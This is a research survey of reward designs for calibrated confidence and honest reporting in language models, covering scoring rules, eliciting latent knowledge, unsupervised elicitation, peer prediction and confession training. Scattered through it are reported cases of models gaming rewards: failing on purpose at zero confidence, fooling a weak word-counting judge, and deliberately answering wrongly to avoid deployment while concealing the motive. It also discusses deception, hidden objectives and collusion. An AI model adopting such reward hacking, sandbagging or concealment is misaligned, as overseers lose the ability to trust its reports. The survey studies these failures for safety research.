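The second property isn't obvious, because a penalty for miscalibration could encourage a model to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report $q = 0$. Under RLCR, that answer has a perfect Brier score but earns 0, which is less than the $p^2$ an honest answer earns on average. If the reward were the Brier term alone, an honest answer with $p = 0.7$ would earn $-0.21$ on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would earn more.

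### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

The log score is also strictly proper, but it can't simply replace the Brier score here. With a correctness reward plus the log score, an honest answer at $p = 0.5$ earns

$$0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$$

on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with $q = 0$ earns 0. Failing on purpose is the better choice for every question on which the model's best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

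Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. If the rule is proper, a model that reports honestly earns $E(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. A tiny change in the report makes no difference at the optimum, so only the change in the chance of being right matters, and

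$$E'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

A better answer therefore never gets a lower reward, provided that a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence level. As confidence rises, $f$ rises and $g$ falls, so the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, and we only need to check the condition there.

RLCR only just meets the condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at $q = 0$. Doubling the weight on the Brier term breaks the condition, because a right answer with no confidence then earns $-1$. The expected reward for stating confidence honestly becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and one half. The log score fails at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 0. It can meet the condition if stated confidence is kept away from 0 and 1 and the score has a small enough weight.

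Tan and colleagues also connect their conditions to the abstention thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Every reward that meets the conditions is a weighted sum of quiz scores at different thresholds, apart from constants added to the rewards for right and wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages. They removed two random passages from each question, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

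| Reward | Failing on purpose pays when | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | $p$ is below 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | $p$ is below 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus the Brier score, with no correctness term | $p$ is below 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

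The rewards that can be gamed reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Training doesn't always lead the model to exploit the loophole. Doubling the Brier term hardly changed accuracy on one mathematics dataset, even on hard problems that the model got right only a third of the time, but it brought accuracy down to almost zero on another. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy. One reward that met them, and that penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence, cut accuracy on the easy problems of the second dataset from 53% to 33%.

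### Calibration after RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions were missing one of their two relevant passages, and another third were missing both. They tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
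|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only (RLVR) | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLVR lowered ECE on its own task, HotpotQA, and raised it everywhere else. In both settings, the RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate (37% and 46%), which is what we would see if it stated 100% confidence for practically every answer. An AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, also fits this. If the starting model was overconfident throughout, its figures imply an average confidence of about 93% in both settings. RLVR therefore seems to have raised stated confidence by about seven percentage points in both. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which would explain the lower ECE there, but barely rose elsewhere. The model didn't write a confidence during RLVR training, and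 the researchers asked for one only afterwards.

RLCR's ECE of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% would have an ECE of 0. That model's Brier score would be 0.235. Training lowered the Brier score from 0.53 to 0.21, so most of the improvement could have come from learning the average success rate. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned something about which of its answers were more likely to be right, and this carried over to the unfamiliar datasets. But its ECE on those datasets was 0.21, which is high for anyone who wants to use the stated probabilities without adjusting them.

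Both the reward and the written discussion of uncertainty contributed to calibration. Without the discussion, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding a discussion to the RLVR model's output lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A separate model can also estimate the probability that an answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.07. When trained and tested on mathematics, RLCR and this classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR was better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, and it doesn't need a second large model.

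The researchers also sampled several responses to the same question and added up the model's stated confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded it, so the model still stated high confidence in contradictory answers.

### Separate updates for the answer and the confidence

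In RLCR, one reward reinforces the whole response, so a badly chosen confidence can reduce the reward for good reasoning. Ma and colleagues argue that this lowers accuracy. On the AIME24 competition problems, their RLCR model got 32.8% right, compared with 40.0% for a model trained only on correctness. They therefore use the correctness reward to update only the reasoning and the answer, and a second reward to update only the confidence.

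The second reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines the response's correctness with the share of sampled responses to that question that are correct. This share is a less noisy signal than a single success or failure. In the paper's ablation, using only the share as the target raised the average ECE from 0.128 to 0.209, because right and wrong responses to the same question then have the same target.

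Absolute error, however, isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose seven of ten responses to a question are right, the model can't tell which, and the target gives equal weight to whether the response is right (1 or 0) and the share of responses that are right (0.7). The target is then 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. Squared error would be smallest at the average target over the ten responses, 0.7, but absolute error is smallest at the median, 0.85.

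Fan and colleagues later trained the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, with all three methods and tested it on a partly different set of mathematics benchmarks. The table shows both studies' results for stated confidence.

| Reward | Ma: accuracy | Ma: ECE | Fan: accuracy | Fan: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 70.6% | 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 68.2% | 0.159 |
| Separate updates | 60.8% | 0.128 | 72.2% | 0.217 |

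Separate updates gave the best accuracy in both studies but the worst calibration in the second. RLCR lowered ECE in both, but it also lowered accuracy by one to two and a half points. I expect such results to keep changing with the details of training, since the differences between methods are often no larger than the differences between studies.

### Probabilities that the model doesn't write as text

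Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to having the model write its confidence as text. If the right confidence is 0.7 and a model writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. Training can remove this extra error by making the model write the same number each time for a given response. But models still tend to write the same few numbers for right and wrong answers.

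The alternative adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model answers, its confidence is the probability of the high-confidence token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. This number varies smoothly with the network's parameters, so training can reduce its squared error directly instead of sampling numbers and rewarding the better ones. In one run, the method reached 75.3% accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks with an ECE of 0.094. It also gave users 372 usable confidence thresholds for deciding which answers to keep, compared with 15 for RLCR.

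The target is still a mixture, which biases it. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being right, but responses to that question are right only 60% of the time on average. With equal weights and eight responses per question, the best readout is about 0.77. Fan and colleagues accept this bias to get a less noisy target.

If a question has a fixed list of options, training can also calibrate the probabilities with which the model picks them. *SanSi* (2026) and *Bongard* (2026) do this by subtracting the chosen option's probability from the correctness reward. Suppose "yes" is right 70% of the time and the model says "yes" with probability 0.9. Saying "yes" then earns $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$ on average and saying "no" earns $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so training makes "yes" less likely. When the probability of "yes" reaches 0.7, both answers earn 0 on average and training no longer favors either one.

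In general, let $p_k$ be the probability that option $k$ is right and $q_k$ the probability that the model picks it. The average update follows

$$\sum_k q_k (p_k - q_k)\,\nabla \ln q_k = -\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2,$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The right-hand side moves every $q_k$ towards $p_k$, just as the Brier score would. This works only if each update treats the subtracted probability as a constant. A model that maximized the average reward itself would say "yes" with probability 0.6 in this example.

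Across three runs, *SanSi* reports ECEs of 0.064 to 0.093 with this reward and 0.079 to 0.100 with ordinary supervised training, at similar accuracy. *Bongard* points out that when the right option is known, training on the Brier score directly gives the same average update with less noise.

### Agreement among samples

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) object to stated confidence because an RLCR model gives different confidence numbers in responses that express the same answer. They instead measure confidence by how much sampled answers agree in meaning. Besides rewarding correctness, they give a correct response credit for the share of other samples that agree with it, and an incorrect response credit for the share that disagree.

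Suppose five of eight responses give the right answer and three give the same wrong one. Each wrong response disagrees with five of the other seven, so it earns a credit of 0.71. If the three wrong answers had all been different, each would have earned 1. Training therefore makes the wrong answers more varied, so agreement becomes a sign that an answer is right.

The average ECE over four sets of questions was 0.108 for a Llama model trained this way and 0.163 for one trained with RLCR. Qwen and Mistral models improved as well. But this reward can also favour wrong answers. With equal weights on the two parts, a response that gives the same favourite answer as all the others receives $2p$ on average, while a wrong answer that no other sample gives receives 1, so the wrong answer has the higher average reward whenever $p$ is below one half. Yu and colleagues recognize that the agreement term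 alone favours scattered errors, and they give it less weight than correctness early in training but more by the end. On HotpotQA, their models were about 1 to 4 percentage points less accurate than models trained only on correctness.

### Rewarding a change in probability

A model's probabilities can also serve as a reward for its actions. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* trains agents to gather information over many steps, rewarding each action by how much it changes the agent's own probability for the true solution. For example, a question to a customer is rewarded if it raises that probability from 5% to 20%. Agents trained this way were better at seeking information than agents rewarded only for outcomes, including on tasks unlike those in training. By contrast, RLVB used a simulator's exact probabilities to grade each action.

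This reward encourages choosing good questions, but it doesn't necessarily make the probabilities accurate. The changes over an episode add up to the final probability minus the initial one. That sum is linear in the final probability, so like the correctness-only reward, it favours putting all the probability on the most likely solution. Adding up changes in the *logarithm* of the probability would instead give the log score, which favours accurate probabilities.

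### How a training algorithm can undo a proper rule

Even a strictly proper reward can produce overconfidence if the algorithm distorts it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation did this to the yes-or-no forecasts described at the start, and a small example shows how. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model samples two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 has the better Brier score by 0.08. If it doesn't, 0.9 is worse by 0.32. On average,

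$$0.7 \times 0.08 - 0.3 \times 0.32 = -0.04,$$

so the reward favours 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal in size. All that counts then is how often each forecast comes out ahead, and 0.9 comes out ahead 70% of the time. Training reinforces the wrong forecast.

According to Bereket and Leskovec, the distortion is small while the sampled forecasts are widely spread and grows as they concentrate. They found the same effect in a language model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained with a log-score reward to predict whether disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The reward was based on results from real experiments. The ECE was 0.29 with GRPO, but 0.04 or less with GRPO without the division and with two other algorithms that don't divide. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, and REINFORCE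 Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case.

Clipping, which Zhou and colleagues blame for some overconfidence, had no systematic effect on these forecasts, even with very tight limits.

Tan and colleagues leave out the division, while Ma and colleagues keep it for their confidence reward. A penalty for moving away from the reference model could also distort the forecasts, because it pulls them toward the old ones even when those are less accurate.

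### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tests these rewards on questions where even the best forecaster is uncertain. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a government would suspend a tariff by a certain date. The model saw only information from before each event. The researchers compared five strictly proper scoring rules as rewards, without GRPO's division or a penalty for diverging from the reference model, and tested the trained models on 965 other questions.

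| Reward | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Rule weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Rule weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The same report scores best under all five rules, and all five improved the forecasts, but the last one did much less for calibration. A proper rule is a weighted average over decisions at different thresholds, and this one gives a 5% threshold less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight it gives a 50% threshold. The model therefore gained almost nothing by distinguishing a 2% event from an 8% one, and only 28.5% of the test events happened. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences among the other four may not mean much.

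Designers must also decide how to score a response that contains no usable forecast. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a penalty of 1, the worst possible Brier score, with a penalty of 0.25, the score a forecast of 50% always receives. Even the smaller penalty gives the model no incentive to omit a forecast, because an honest forecast of $p$ receives an average penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25.

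Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, had less success with single outcomes. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Training failed when they rewarded the model with the Brier score against the actual result. They give two reasons. First, a single result is a noisy target. If teams in a certain position win 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% is correct, but it still receives a penalty of 0.49 each time such a team loses. Second, the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning, because when an unlikely win happens, training reinforces whatever reasoning led to a high forecast, however poor it was. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize it.

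Singh and colleagues replaced the single result with the share of past games that teams in similar positions had won, and they kept the updates away from the reasoning by omitting or masking it. Without reasoning, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model that had no training on the task. But the frontier model and a simple statistical table matched its Brier score, so the training mostly taught the model what past frequencies already showed. The method also needs many comparable past cases, which most news questions don't have. The survey discusses another substitute for single outcomes, market prices, which arrive more often and are less noisy but include the market's mistakes.

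Turtel and colleagues succeeded with single outcomes, so noise alone doesn't make this kind of training fail. Their model was much larger and their questions were more varied, but the two experiments don't show which difference mattered.

### What a calibrated number leaves open

Even when RLCR works as intended, the model states its confidence in only one answer. A model that gives appendicitis a 60% chance may put the other 40% on a kidney stone or spread it over twenty conditions. Puri and colleagues therefore have the model list several answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score of the confidences. With three answers, each Brier term has a weight of one third, well below the limit of 1 above which the model can gain reward by choosing wrong answers.

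On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, a model trained this way listed an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient. Three separate responses from an RLCR model contained an average of 0.65 and used almost three times as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer. This may be partly because the reward doesn't depend on the list's order. The list also still stops at three diagnoses, so any remaining probability is unassigned.

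A complete and accurate distribution over answers can still hide differences that matter. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a painting that makes half of its viewers content and half of them sad. The same 50/50 forecast would be right if every viewer were torn between the two feelings. A proper scoring rule gives the forecast the same score in both cases, although asking who the viewer is would improve it only in the first. The paper's method has the model list the viewpoints in a population, how common each one is, and how people who hold it would answer. But several different lists can fit the data equally well, so the score leaves the choice of list underdetermined. The method settles that choice by adding a small penalty for each viewpoint, which favours shorter lists.

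The reward also doesn't make the model act on the probability it states. Damani and colleagues' separate classifier was almost as well calibrated as RLCR on HotpotQA, though it played no part in choosing the answers. A model could likewise learn to compute an accurate confidence in one part of the network and choose its actions with another. In a mild version of this, Sin and colleagues rewarded agents for correct lists, which made the lists much more accurate but hardly improved the agents' results.

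Finally, the number the model states is the probability that the *grader* will accept the answer. If the reference answers contain errors, a well-trained model will learn to predict those errors too. On questions that nobody can grade, the scoring rule has no outcome to compare the number with.

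## Honest reports on questions whose answers cannot be checked

Scoring rules need a known outcome, but nobody can supply one for some of the questions people most want to ask, such as whether a program contains a flaw too subtle for its reviewers to find. Developers can instead use labels for easier questions, the consistency of a model's own answers, the answers of other models, or a judge's opinion of how frankly a model has reported its faults. With each of these substitutes, some dishonest way of answering can receive at least as much reward as an honest one.

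### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its core is a *predictor*, which takes camera video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting the predictor to report such facts.

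One approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label the answers in situations they can fully understand, and training rewards the reporter for matching the labels. Two very different reporters would match them perfectly. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* instead predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

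| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | safe | safe | safe |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | gone | gone | gone |
| Clumsy, visible tampering hides a theft | gone | gone | gone |
| Undetectable tampering hides a theft | gone | safe | "safe", or no label |

If people label the last case, they get it wrong, so training favours the simulator. If they leave it out, both reporters get the same score.

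This is the same identification problem as in the treatment example, where beliefs of 0.3 and 0.99 led to the same rewarded action. Here, even if the predictor's belief were completely settled, the reward would not determine which rule turns that belief into a report. Asking for probabilities doesn't help, because a strictly proper scoring rule would reward the best forecast of the human label, which the simulator also provides.

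*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns this argument into two theorems about agents that perform optimally in every training situation. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent among these agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The second theorem shows that this risk exists, but not how large it is. It also doesn't cover methods that favour one kind of agent over another, for instance by examining a network's internals. Even an honest answer, in the paper's sense, gives only the agent's best guess, not how sure the agent is of it.

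Better labels push the failure to harder cases but don't prevent it. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. A human operator uses flaw 9 to hide a theft and labels the case correctly, while an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 misses the theft. A reporter that simulates this observer loses reward, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, gets every label right. That reporter fails later, when the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

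Christiano and colleagues also look for reasons why training might favor the translator even when the scores are equal. One idea is to penalize computing time, since the translator doesn't have to simulate anyone. In their counterexample, a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft itself is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point takes less computing time than one that waits to find out whether the diamond is stolen.

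### What consistency can and can't rule out

A developer can check whether a model's answers fit together without knowing which of them are right. The probabilities of a statement and its negation, for example, should add up to 1. A model that gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation must be wrong about at least one of them. Changing the answers to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the total Brier score by 0.02 whether the statement is true or false, so enforcing consistency guarantees a small improvement.

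Passing the test proves very little, though. A model that answers 0.5 to every statement and its negation passes. So does a model that is certain Sydney is the capital of Australia, Canberra isn't, and the prime minister therefore works outside Canberra. Adding related questions doesn't solve this. Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, and any four probabilities that add up to 1 give consistent answers to every question about the two statements. Consistency therefore leaves three numbers undetermined for two statements, and 1,023 for ten.

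Consistency across situations is a harder test for a dishonest reporter. In the vault, people might compare two nearly identical cases, one with obvious tampering and one with subtle tampering. A human simulator would report tampering only in the first case, and that inconsistency would look suspicious. But a more elaborate reporter could choose answers that look consistent under any check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such cheating strategy always exists, although they call their argument far from watertight.

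Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, builds consistency into the training of a probe. The probe reads the model's activations after "yes, the claim is true" and after "no, it isn't", and gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training uses no labels and minimizes

$$\bigl(p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency. The second is there to rule out answering 0.5 to everything.

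| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second term prevents the uninformative answer but rewards overconfidence, because certainty scores best even when the evidence supports only 70%. The last two rows are opposites with the same score, so the loss can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood.

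### Letting a model label its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of true-or-false labels that fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a labelled dataset $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

Here $P$ is the pre-trained model's probability for the label $y_i$ on example $x_i$ when its prompt contains the other examples with their labels, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between predictability and consistency. Labelling everything "true" would make each label easy to predict from the rest, but the contradiction count prevents this because two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right. The search starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time.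 It keeps every change that raises the score and, early on, some that lower it.

Llama 3 models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct labels at checking solutions to grade-school maths problems and at recognizing common misconceptions. The method was 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model that used no human labels. On average, this version did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

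Coherence alone can't explain this success, because many wrong labelings are coherent too. The true labels must also form a pattern that the pre-trained model can already continue easily. Wen and colleagues tested a case where the correct labels lacked this advantage. They built poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing.

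In that test the model had no way to identify the right concept. Finding a wrong one would be a more worrying failure. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with Llama 3.1 models. It compares methods that use no labels, including CCS, with *easy-to-hard* methods, which train on labels for a much simpler task. One experiment used pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation instead usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. The methods picked up an irrelevant feature in place of correctness more often when that feature was more noticeable.

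The prompt asked whether each statement by a politician was factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods on a mix of maths solutions and political value judgments, which have no correct answer. Ideally, a method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. On an index where 50% means equal confidence in both, every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. According to the researchers' summary, one method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

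Another test involved spotting malicious computer commands after training on data that were at least 99% safe. The best method was an easy-to-hard probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it gave a malicious sequence a lower truth score than a safe one 87% of the time, and no other method exceeded 75%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's rate was only 67%. Combining methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

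Even these figures slightly overstate the unsupervised probes' accuracy, because Canavan and colleagues used the true labels to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "true". In real use there would be no such labels, so nobody would notice if a method that looked coherent and confident had learned political leaning instead of truth.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* uses other people's answers in place of the missing outcome. Suppose two reviewers report whether a restaurant was noisy. Both find it noisy on 40% of visits, both find it quiet on 30%, and they disagree on the remaining 30%, with each equally likely to be the one who heard noise. Each reviewer therefore hears noise on 55% of visits.

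Honest reviewers who are paid 1 whenever they agree earn 0.7 on average. But if both always write "noisy", whatever they heard, they earn 1. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, because neither reviewer gains by changing strategy alone and the reports contain no information. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes such equilibria as a long-standing weakness of the approach, because payments could lead otherwise honest people to report dishonestly. The paper builds on a remedy by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which pays for agreement about the same restaurant and subtracts a penalty for agreement between reports on different restaurants. Reviewers who always write "noisy" agree in both cases, so they earn nothing.

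Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply another payment to language models. One model's answer $A_s$ earns points for helping an *expert*, which can be a much smaller model, to predict another model's answer $A_t$:

$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t).$$

An answer scores 0 if the expert can learn nothing about $A_t$ from it. The table gives the average payments in the restaurant example, assuming the expert knows how the reviewers behave.

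| What both reviewers do | Pay for agreement | Agreement minus penalty | Log formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they heard | 0.70 | 0.195 | 0.079 |
| Always write "noisy" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the opposite of what they heard | 0.70 | 0.195 | 0.079 |

Both improved payments reward honesty more than saying nothing, but they reward systematic lying just as much as honesty. The reports in the last row predict each other just as well as honest ones do, and, as with CCS, reversing every answer leaves the score unchanged.

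Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts start from the same prior probabilities, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. A weaker version holds even when their priors differ, provided the pool is large and varied enough. The theorem requires experts to report accurate probabilities given how the others behave. If the expert in the example keeps assuming the reviewers are honest while both always write "quiet", the reviewers receive a reward of $\ln(0.30/0.45^2) = 0.39$ each time, about five times the reward for honest answering.

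To test the method, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. The expert, a model with only 135 million parameters, scored the answers, and DPO trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy without any correct labels. It also worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. But three of the four copies answered honestly, and the comparisons were fixed in advance, so the trained model could not discover that colluding with others might earn higher scores.

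When two or three of the four models were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher in most cases, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The method often works better with weaker experts. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't work out the answer itself relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. In another test, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert correlated with correctness at 0.19, and scores from the 7-billion-parameter expert at −0.16. When a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24.

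The relationship between average score and accuracy also varied widely by subject. The correlation was 0.80 across mathematics categories, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. One possible reason is shared misconceptions. If most models have learned the same myth, repeating it predicts their answers better than the truth does. Shnayder and colleagues mention a related problem, found by others, in which people coordinate on an unintended signal because it earns a higher reward than reporting the intended one. One such signal is what a typical person would say, which language models trained on similar text can all access.

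### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for honesty about its own conduct. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a *confession*, a report in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model grades only how complete and accurate this report is. The grade never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission.

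OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination, scheming and broken instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to admit was higher. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and 7% if it misbehaved in 60%. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to real confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

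The confession judge doesn't need to know whether the model actually broke a rule. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the argument for why this can work is that honesty is the "path of least resistance". Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick that fools them works 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that used the trick can point to the exact lines of code, and the judge can easily check them. If $h$ is the chance that the judge credits an honest admission and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty pays whenever

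$$h > d.$$

OpenAI tested this idea by using a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge caught fewer and fewer violations. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. This is good evidence that a judge that can be fooled doesn't always lead to dishonest confessions, but weaker evidence that the confession reward caused the improvement. There was no comparison run with only the main reward, and the model may have become better at recognizing the trick because it had learned to use it.

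Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective. Results got worse on one test, in which the model reads that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. After deliberately answering questions wrongly, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but not to doing so to stay under the limit. Most of these cases were borderline, but the confessions left out the motive, which a judge would find hardest to check.

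A small-scale reproduction with Qwen3-8B used the same word-counting task but rewarded confessions according to the true word counts. Confessions became more honest with training and stayed honest when the prompt pressured the model to look successful. But when told to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, the model admitted only about 3% of its failures. Making untrained models number every word before confessing removed most of their false reports, so they had mainly failed to check their work. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) studies a related method, self-report fine-tuning, on models with hidden objectives. Questioning the trained models detected these objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed objectives and false alarms) of 0.98 out of 1. The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

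The main objection to confessions concerns faults that a judge can't see. A false report that nothing went wrong looks the same as a true one, and checking either is as hard as checking the original answer. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would accept a denial 99% of the time, but would understand and credit a technical admission only 95% of the time. By the inequality, denial then earns more reward. The model could even admit a few trivial faults to make its report look thorough.

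Under the inequality, admission is again the better choice if the model thinks there is a 10% chance that the judge will notice the tampering, because denial then succeeds only 90% of the time. Developers can encourage admission by giving the judge more computing time or by heavily penalizing omissions of serious faults. Both methods work only as long as the model can't predict what the judge will miss.

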